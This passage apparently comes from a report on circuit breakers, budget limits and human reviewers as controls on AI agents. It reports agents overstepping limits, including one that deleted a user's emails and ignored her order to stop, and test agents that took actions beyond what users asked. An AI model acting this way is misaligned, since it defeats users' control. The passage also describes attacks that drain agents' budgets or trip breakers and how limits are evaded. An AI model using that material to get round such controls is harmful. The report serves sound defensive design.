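Prompting an agent to finish often ends a loop. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that carries out a 16-step genetic analysis with a 30-billion-parameter model on a local computer. When the software detected repeated identical calls, it prompted the model to stop using tools and write its summary. The prompt ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached the limit of 200 tool calls per step.

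Of the 12 steps in which the prompt ended the loop, eight succeeded and four failed. An agent can also reach its call limit after finishing the work. Across 16 runs, Guo and colleagues found six steps in which the agent had used up its calls although valid output files were already on disk. These numbers are small, and no attacker was trying to make the agent ignore the prompt.

Blocking a repeated call prevents its side effects but doesn't necessarily save money. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested a blocker that returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running a repeated call. Without the blocker, the agent ran at least one repeated call in 57.3% of tasks. The blocker reduced this to 5.7%, but the agent still proposed repeated calls in 71% of tasks, about as often as before. The agent also used slightly more tokens with the blocker, because the model had to write each call before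 the software could block it.

The team then trained the model, Qwen3-8B, on its own loops, teaching it to prefer the action that had eventually ended each loop. The trained agent proposed repeated calls in only 14% of tasks and used about half as many tokens, with similar success.

These agents were especially prone to loops because the software regularly summarised their history to save space. The agent looped in 57% of tasks with summarised history and 29% with the full history. When the researchers removed the record of the agent's last call, it repeated that call 49% of the time, compared with 3% when the record was present. An attacker could therefore encourage loops by sending very long results, which would force the software to summarise more often.

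Software that blocks repeated calls also needs to end the run after a set number of refusals. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* warns that a model can keep retrying a blocked call if nothing ends the run. The company's recommended settings record a repeat at two calls, block it at three and stop the run at six.

OpenDev first skips the repeated call and warns the model. If the call recurs, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to continue. Bui argues that this is more robust than a warning alone, because a model can ignore a warning but cannot bypass a pause.

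The same difference applies to alerts sent to people, which don't stop an agent until someone responds. The $50,000 accounting agent would have made about 2,500 more calls, costing about $8,300, if someone had taken ten minutes to respond to an alert. A hard limit of 200 calls would have stopped it after it had spent about $670.

### The circuit breaker's three states

Circuit breakers in software come from distributed systems, in which many services call each other over a network. When one service fails, others may keep retrying and overload it. A breaker prevents this by temporarily blocking calls to the failed service. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) credits the pattern to Nygard's 2007 work.

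The breaker has three states, named after those of an electrical circuit:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: the software refuses calls immediately.
- Half-open: after a waiting period, the software allows a trial call. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

*HiveMind* (2026), which schedules the work of several agents, gives exact rules. If e of the last n requests failed, the breaker opens when:

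e / n ≥ 0.5, with n ≥ 20

After ten seconds, the breaker allows one trial request. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends a separate breaker for each outside service an agent uses. Its example breaker opens after five consecutive timeouts or a 50% error rate over a minute, then allows a trial request every 30 seconds. The waiting period keeps the breaker from rapidly opening and closing when a service is unreliable.

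These rules suit failing services better than manipulated agents. A malicious tool can return valid results while it prolongs the work, so the error rate stays at zero and the breaker does not open. If the breaker does open, the attacker can wait and let the trial call succeed.

A breaker for the triage agent's pages therefore needs different rules. The company has to make four choices:

| Choice | Question | Example |
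|---|---|---|
| Trip condition | What opens the breaker? | Three pages about one ticket within an hour |
| Scope | What does it halt? | Further pages about that ticket |
| Safe state | What happens to the case in the meantime? | The ticket stays open at its current priority and joins a person's queue |
| Reset rule | When can pages resume? | After a person reviews the ticket |

The safe state matters because halting the agent does not fix the customer's problem. If the breaker also closed the ticket, a false alarm could hide a real outage. The company also needs to test that the halt works, because *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that the pause, cancel and timeout functions in agent frameworks do not always prevent an action from taking effect.

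An automatic reset would take less work than a person's review, but the attacker could wait for it. If the breaker reset every hour, the attacker could still cause three pages an hour, or 72 a day.

### Bounded Autonomy: one budget per subtask

An agent can exceed a limit by retrying if each retry comes with a new allowance. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. Before the agent starts, trusted software divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. Each subtask gets a single token budget, which the agent cannot renew by retrying, restarting or renaming the work.

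The budget B depends on how much similar work normally needs:

B = (1 + ε) × max(Ŷ, q)

Here Ŷ is a high estimate based on normal runs, q is the most the first request could use, and ε is a 2% margin. Every model and tool call goes through a gateway, which reserves tokens before each model call and refuses any call the budget cannot cover. The software checks a trusted record, such as the order database, before accepting a subtask as complete.

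The gateway also halts a subtask if it detects repeated errors, identical calls or no progress. The system reserves 10% of the total token budget for recovery so that a brief fault doesn't end the whole task. All subtasks share this reserve and a maximum of three recovery attempts.

The team tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but none of the new limits. Without an attack, both completed 76% of tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash and used almost the same number of tokens.

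The researchers then tried three attacks: adding long, irrelevant text after several tool calls, returning one enormous tool result, and sending false timeout errors. For the false errors, their software intercepted a tool call before it ran, reported a timeout and told the agent to retry. The table shows the results for each attack at its highest strength.

| Attack | Tokens without limits | Tokens with limits | Share of extra tokens avoided | Effect of the limits on task success |
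|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 65% | Fell from 57% to 43% |
| One result of 512 kilobytes | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 96% | Fell by 3 percentage points |
| Up to four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 30% | Rose from 43% to 48% |

Chen, Lyu and colleagues report that the limits reduced total token use by only 5.1% under false timeouts. One reason is that this attack added only about 39,000 tokens to the roughly 179,000 the agent normally used, so there was little to save. The attack did far more harm to task completion. Even with the limits, the agent completed 48% of tasks instead of 76%.

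The five-point gain in success rate over the comparison agent is not strong evidence that the limits help against false errors, because it amounts to about six tasks and the limits lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate at the highest strength of the same attack.

The recovery reserve raised the Qwen agent's task completion rate from 31% to 55% across all strengths of the false-timeout attack, and from 23% to 64% for the enormous results. A system that only halted would therefore have controlled costs by abandoning much more legitimate work.

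These attacks all followed a fixed script, so the experiment did not test the system against an attacker who adapts to it. If the trusted software works as intended, such an attacker still could not make a run exceed its total budget, but might learn to use almost all of it or to interrupt the most important subtask. The design also needs a list of subtasks in advance, which is easier to write for changing an airline booking than for investigating an unfamiliar fault.

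### Persistent Billable State: four limits before each model call

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues used simpler limits that do not require a list of subtasks. Before the agent sends its history back to the model, the software checks four things. With the team's moderate settings, it stops the agent if:

- the prompt exceeds 20,000 tokens in one turn, or 50,000 over the session
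- the prompt grows abnormally from one turn to the next
- the agent exceeds five consecutive turns with tool calls, three calls in one turn or 15 calls in all
- the session costs more than $0.10

If Δp is the growth in the prompt since the last turn and p₁ is the length of the first prompt, abnormal growth means:

Δp > 10,000, or Δp > 2,000 and Δp / p₁ > 3

Without the limits, the 69 attacked sessions for which the team had prices cost $0.82 on average and up to $3.40, while the most expensive normal session cost $0.025. The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the software stopped all of them at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. In a live test, it stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

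The growth check triggered most of the stops, so the team also wrote seven test sequences with full knowledge of the settings, most of them designed to stay below the growth threshold. The other limits stopped these, and no sequence cost more than $0.105. Spending went slightly over $0.10 because the software adds up the cost after each call and can only block the next one.

This is better evidence about adaptive attackers than the fixed attacks on Bounded Autonomy, but it is still limited because the researchers tested the sequences offline, without a live attacker who could respond to each block. An attacker could also stay below the limit in each session and start more sessions, and a thousand sessions at $0.09 each would cost the company $90.

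The limits mistakenly stopped long tasks much more often than short ones. On ordinary requests, the growth check stopped only 2 of 1,050 runs by mistake. But the limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows that needed eight to 12 steps. After the team changed this rule to account for the growth of the history, it interrupted none of them, although the $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven.

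In a separate test of 24 long tasks, the agent completed 13 with a fixed spending limit of $0.10. The limit interrupted nine others, each after the agent had passed nine of the task's ten milestones. The agent completed 22 tasks with a schedule that released up to $0.16 as the software verified progress. Zhang and colleagues caution that this result does not show that checking progress helped, because the agent also had more money to spend.

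No single limit covers every kind of excess work:

| Limit | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 200 tool calls per step in RADAgent | A few very long or expensive calls |
| Retries | Three recovery attempts per run in Bounded Autonomy | New work that does not count as a retry |
| Time | 35 minutes per run in Bounded Autonomy | Fast, expensive calls |
| Spending | $0.10 per session in *Persistent Billable State* | Many cheap sessions |

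Public code often lacks such limits, as the scan by Hou and colleagues also found. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects that provide MCP servers or connections. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, and just one limited spending. The maintainers of MCP's Python software told the researchers that the application running the agent should limit what returns to the model.

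### Why most alarms can be false

If attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector can be false. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 cases are malicious loops. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches nine of them. If it also flags 2% of the other 990 cases, it raises about 20 false alarms, so only nine of its 29 alarms, or 31%, are correct.

In general, if p is the share of cases that are malicious, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

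p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

If only one case in 1,000 were malicious, the same detector would be right about 4% of the time.

These rates are close to those of George and colleagues' combined detector, which caught 86% of unproductive cycles and flagged about 2% of the other runs. Cycles occurred in 3.6% of the runs, so about 62% of its alarms were right. If cycles had occurred in 1% of the runs, only about 30% would have been.

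A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real attacks that the detector flags and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. About eight of the ten remaining alarms would then be real attacks, but the company would miss two of the ten attacks instead of one.

A false alarm about an attack can still be useful if the detector has found an accidental loop worth stopping. But if it has interrupted useful work, pausing one ticket for a few minutes does much less harm than cancelling a nearly finished task. Sending every alarm to a person would add to the reviewers' workload.

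### Deliberate tripping

An attacker can also trip the breaker on purpose to stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can interrupt a task by using up the session's budget. The Bounded Autonomy tests show that this could matter in practice. When the researchers added long text four times, the agent completed fewer tasks with the limits than without them, a loss equivalent to about 18 of the 127 tasks.

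Shared breakers are especially exposed. With the default settings in *HiveMind*, ten failed requests out of 20 block everyone's requests for at least ten seconds. Suppose that a share a of the requests come from an attacker, that only those requests fail, and that the software picks each trial request at random. The expected number of waiting periods before a trial succeeds is:

1 / (1 − a)

This gives two waiting periods, or about 20 seconds, if the attacker sends half the requests, and ten periods if they send 90%. The attacker could start again as soon as the breaker closed.

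Narrowing the scope limits the damage. Suppose the triage agent has 500 open tickets. An attacker owns four of them, and 20 of the others need an engineer.

| What the breaker halts | Other customers' tickets affected |
|---|---|
| The whole agent | 496 |
| All pages | 20 |
| Pages about one customer's tickets | 0 |
| Pages about one ticket | 0 |

However, narrow breakers can let a large attack through. With a limit of three pages per ticket, an attacker with 50 tickets could still cause 150 pages. The company could add a limit per customer and a higher one for the whole service. Once the service-wide limit is reached, combining further alerts into a single message to the engineer would be safer than blocking them, because some could be real.

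A breaker on one ticket can still harm an honest customer if an attacker can pose as them. The attacker could send three false emergencies on the customer's ticket, which would open the breaker and block the page for a real emergency an hour later. To reduce this risk, the breaker could block only the pages that customers' messages trigger, and alerts from the monitoring system could have a separate limit.

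## Evidence on people as circuit breakers

When an automatic limit stops an agent, the case often goes to a person. Experiments show that people miss many harmful actions when they have to approve every step. They seem to push back more when the decision is larger, such as approving a whole plan. Experienced users interrupt agents more often than beginners. None of the studies below tested a person whose only job is to restart a halted agent.

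### Approving, watching and resetting

A person can act as a circuit breaker in three roles, which differ most in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Role | When the person acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Before each action | The agent waits |
| Watcher | While the agent is working | The agent continues |
| Resetter | After something has halted the agent | The agent stays halted |

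For the triage agent, an approver would confirm every page before it went to the engineer. A watcher would follow the queue and stop the agent if it began paging too often. A resetter would be alerted only when the automatic breaker blocked a fourth page about the same ticket within an hour, and would then decide whether pages could resume.

Rejecting a request blocks only one action, and the agent can propose another straight away. Approval therefore works as a circuit breaker only if a rejection also halts related actions.

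A person supervising an agent needs a stop control that works outside the model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

### How often approvers say no

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from the company's coding agent. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who didn't know what it measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers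 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six, so adding their judgment to the check would have helped very little. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people for constant confirmation doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the automatic check still let 11% of the commands through.

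The 13.6% may be too low for people doing their own work, because the testers weren't risking their own files or projects. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product. The decline over a session probably applies better to other kinds of agent than the exact rate does, though an engineer may find a support ticket easier to judge than a computer command.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying access to an airport lounge. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

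The gap may have arisen because Yan described each action in plain language and showed only 18 of them, more than a third of which overstepped the task. The 59.6% may understate how closely people paid attention, because some of the extra actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed.

Another group in the same experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, so fewer requests did not make them more careful. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, which makes the comparison less reliable.

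Surveys also suggest that people don't review approval requests carefully enough. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some of its actions without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear of more problems and also approve more requests,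 although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead examined behaviour, using 400 GitHub users' 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written code fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of it.

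Many people turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces part of the problem to the requests, which show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information.

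### Watching and interrupting

As people gain experience with agents, they tend to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based on millions of interactions with its models. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

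Users sometimes interrupted agents because of the kind of runaway work that a circuit breaker should catch. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic's model attributed 17% of interruptions to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing context or a correction.

These figures describe one coding product between late 2025 and early 2026, and people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up after ten. More importantly, an interruption rate doesn't show how often people should have interrupted but didn't. A careful user with a reliable agent could have the same rate as a careless user with an unreliable one.

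In the surveys, 69% of practitioners said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 57% of developers said they watched the output and intervened when needed. Wu and colleagues found that developers intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Developers may therefore be better at noticing that an agent has misunderstood its task than at spotting a dangerous step when it has understood the task. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, which they would need to catch what they missed at the time.

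Someone also has to be there to watch the agent. In January 2026, roughly one in a thousand uninterrupted turns in Claude Code lasted more than 45 minutes. A person who looked away for that long could have missed most of the $50,000 accounting loop.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias in medicine

Doctors have dealt with automated warnings for much longer than software developers have. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. They also paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts. One hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant.

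Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions against equating overrides with fatigue, since an override may be a response to a duplicate or a known exception. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, some alerts were for refills of a painkiller that the patient already tolerated. Each additional alert was more likely to be overridden, and the researchers suggest suppressing such repeats. This applies fairly directly to a triage agent that keeps escalating a case its reviewer has already judged.

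Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using what they believed was a new AI system. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
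|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The system was simulated, and real systems may be wrong less often. Still, a reviewer who has seen a triage agent make many good escalations could develop the same misplaced trust.

Training is not a complete remedy either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and for half the doctors, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. After adjustment, that group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the errors affected only those three cases,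 accuracy on them was about 28 points lower.

Results from ordinary care are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't and found no detectable difference in their decisions. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. However, the comparison didn't test whether they would have caught deliberately false advice, which matters more for manipulated feedback.

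### When a reviewer falls behind

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer can only handle so many cases, which is the weakness behind OWASP's threat of overwhelming the human in the loop. Suppose the reviewer of the triage agent's escalations handles 5 cases an hour and 3 genuine ones arrive. If manipulated feedback causes 3 more escalations an hour, 6 cases arrive and the backlog grows by 1 an hour. With λ for hourly arrivals, μ for the number of cases the reviewer can handle in an hour and t for the hours so far, a new case waits:

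wait = (λ − μ) × t / μ

After 8 hours, the wait would be (6 − 5) × 8 / 5 = 1.6 hours, or 96 minutes. A customer who reported at 11 a.m. that invoices were due at noon would miss the deadline. If the manipulated cases then stopped, the reviewer would need another 4 hours to clear the backlog.

Merging the 3 repeats into one case an hour brings arrivals down to 4, which the reviewer can handle. The wait would still be longer than usual, because real cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. If both vary at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before review:

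wait = λ / [μ × (μ − λ)]

This is 18 minutes at 3 arrivals an hour and 48 minutes at 4. Merging prevents endless growth, but the attacker still causes some delay.

The backlog could also stay at zero while the quality of review falls. The reviewer spends 12 minutes on each case when handling 5 an hour. They could keep up with all 6 cases by cutting that to 10 minutes, and a manager who watched only the queue length would see no problem.

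Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when reviewers tire. In the simulation, a reviewer who has already checked ℓ actions catches a dangerous one with probability:

r = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

In one setting of Turan's simulation, the reviewer could check 25 actions before tiring. Sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only that escalating every action can let more dangerous ones through than escalating some, if people tire in roughly this way.

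### What stock-market trading halts show

US stock exchanges have used market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading, since 1988, according to a filing with the SEC, the US markets regulator. The exchanges adopted them after the panic of the 1987 crash to give people time to gather information.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was partly a feedback loop between machines. A program sold a large number of stock-index futures at a pace set by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought these contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The triage agent makes a similar mistake if it treats its own escalation as new evidence of urgency.

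The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The fall did not reach the 10% threshold for a market-wide halt, but software at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers then returned and prices began to recover. Nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause, but it was automatic and far too quick for a person to have ordered it.

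Regulators responded with five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced these with price bands, which block trades too far from the recent price. They also lowered the market-wide thresholds. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* explains that trading now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% halt occurred four times in ten days in March 2020.

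China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. According to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. on the first day, and the market closed at 1:33 p.m. After the pause, the index therefore took only about six minutes to reach the 7% threshold. On 7 January, trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night.

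BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) reports the regulator's view that China's market circuit breaker had increased volatility. But a spokesman denied it was the main cause of the slump, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts complained that the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

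Traders who expect a trading halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the effect and compares the model's predictions with trading data. In US futures from 2013 to 2020, volatility and trading rose as the market approached a halt, and volatility rose more steeply near the threshold. However, a market near a halt has already fallen sharply, and whatever caused the fall could also explain much of the volatility.

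By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020, and that prices settled afterwards. The WFE represents the exchanges that operate these halts, so it isn't neutral.

Researchers also disagree about China. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that individual shares were pulled more strongly towards their upper price limits as a market-wide halt approached, sixfold by one measure. But the finding comes from a small group of shares that were rising while the market collapsed, so it is weak evidence that the approaching halt caused panic selling. Overall, the magnet effect is plausible but unsettled.

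Trading halts differ from agent circuit breakers in several ways:

- Traders can see how close the market is to a halt and lose money if they can't sell. Most customers of a triage agent don't know how close it is to its limit.
- A market-wide halt stops everyone, while a company can block pages about one ticket and leave the rest alone.
- A clock, not a person, normally restarts trading. Halts therefore provide evidence about the value of a pause but not about human resetters.
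- Price is a single number that updates continuously. Urgency has no equivalent.

Two lessons still seem to carry over. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, advises setting a wider threshold where large swings are normal and looking for direct evidence of malfunction as well as a price fall. Similarly, a company should base its paging limit on what happens in a busy but genuine incident, and check whether the agent is making progress. China's experience also suggests leaving enough room between a brief pause and a complete shutdown for people to act on what they learn during the pause.

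### Should companies rely on people at all?

The argument for leaving people out is serious. Approvers miss most dangerous commands in some tests and do worse as requests accumulate. Experience and training help less than one would hope. People may also respond too slowly to stop a fast loop like the accounting agent's. When Anthropic compared people with an automatic check, the people added almost nothing to it. Reviewers can also be deceived, so their approval does not prove an action is safe. A company might therefore do better to spend its money on automatic limits.

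But most of this evidence comes from people who answer a stream of small requests, which is a different job from making a few well-chosen decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. Part of this gap must arise because a plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject it simply because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap shows that people who click through small requests will object when they have something substantial to judge.

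In Yan's experiment, people who had set rules saw fewer requests but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who saw every action. So a company that asks people to decide less often also has to choose the right moments to ask and give them a reason to look closely.

The reply is more convincing for resetters than for approvers. A resetter can take ten minutes to decide, because the automatic breaker has already stopped the agent. They can also find out things the agent can't, for example by phoning the customer whose ticket caused the pages. No one has yet tested whether resetters would investigate each case or start clicking "resume" out of habit.

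### Designing a human circuit breaker

A reviewer should see the effect of the decision before the agent's explanation of it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without a close look. For the triage agent, the request could start with the facts: the breaker has blocked a fourth page, all three earlier pages followed messages from one account, and resuming would wake the engineer.

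The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's summary. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. Doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. A test export would be more independent than another model's opinion, but nobody has measured how much it would help a reviewer.

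Limiting escalations per source protects the reviewer's time. The queue calculation is a reason to merge repeated escalations from one customer into a single case that shows how many there were. A new fault or a monitoring alert should still open a separate case, or one customer's complaints could hide a real emergency.

The company must also decide what happens when nobody answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems that resume only after an explicit, recorded decision, so silence does not count as approval. The ticket shouldn't close without an answer either. After 15 minutes, for example, the software could pass the case to a second person while monitoring alerts continue to reach the engineer.

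Stopping should be easier than restarting. Anyone on duty could have the authority to halt pages about a ticket without asking a manager, since mistakenly halting them for one ticket does limited harm. Restarting could require a named person to record why the breaker opened, what evidence they checked and whether the cause is gone. If the same breaker opens again that day, a different person could decide whether to restart, so that nobody simply repeats their own earlier judgment.

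Claude Code's reset rule is weaker than this. After its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The agent can't continue unsupervised, but the user takes on a task that Anthropic's testers did badly, just when the agent has been proposing actions that the check flags as risky.

Drills can show whether the arrangement works. A company could occasionally put harmless test cases among the real ones, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and measure how often reviewers catch them and how long they take. The tests should include genuine emergencies as well as false ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything would pass a test made up only of false alarms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes rotating people between tasks, giving reviewers cases they have the expertise to judge,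 and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

Real halts deserve a review too. After the four US trading halts of March 2020, the SEC asked exchanges to study them, which led to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it works. The people responsible must be able to:

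- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

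The law doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. But for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 14 sets no response time, requires no drills and doesn't specify who may restart a halted system. A developer could therefore provide a working stop button without showing that anyone would press it in time, although the requirement for *effective* oversight arguably demands more.

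Article 14 and the rule on feedback loops both apply from the same postponed dates, December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 14 probably would not cover the triage agent either.
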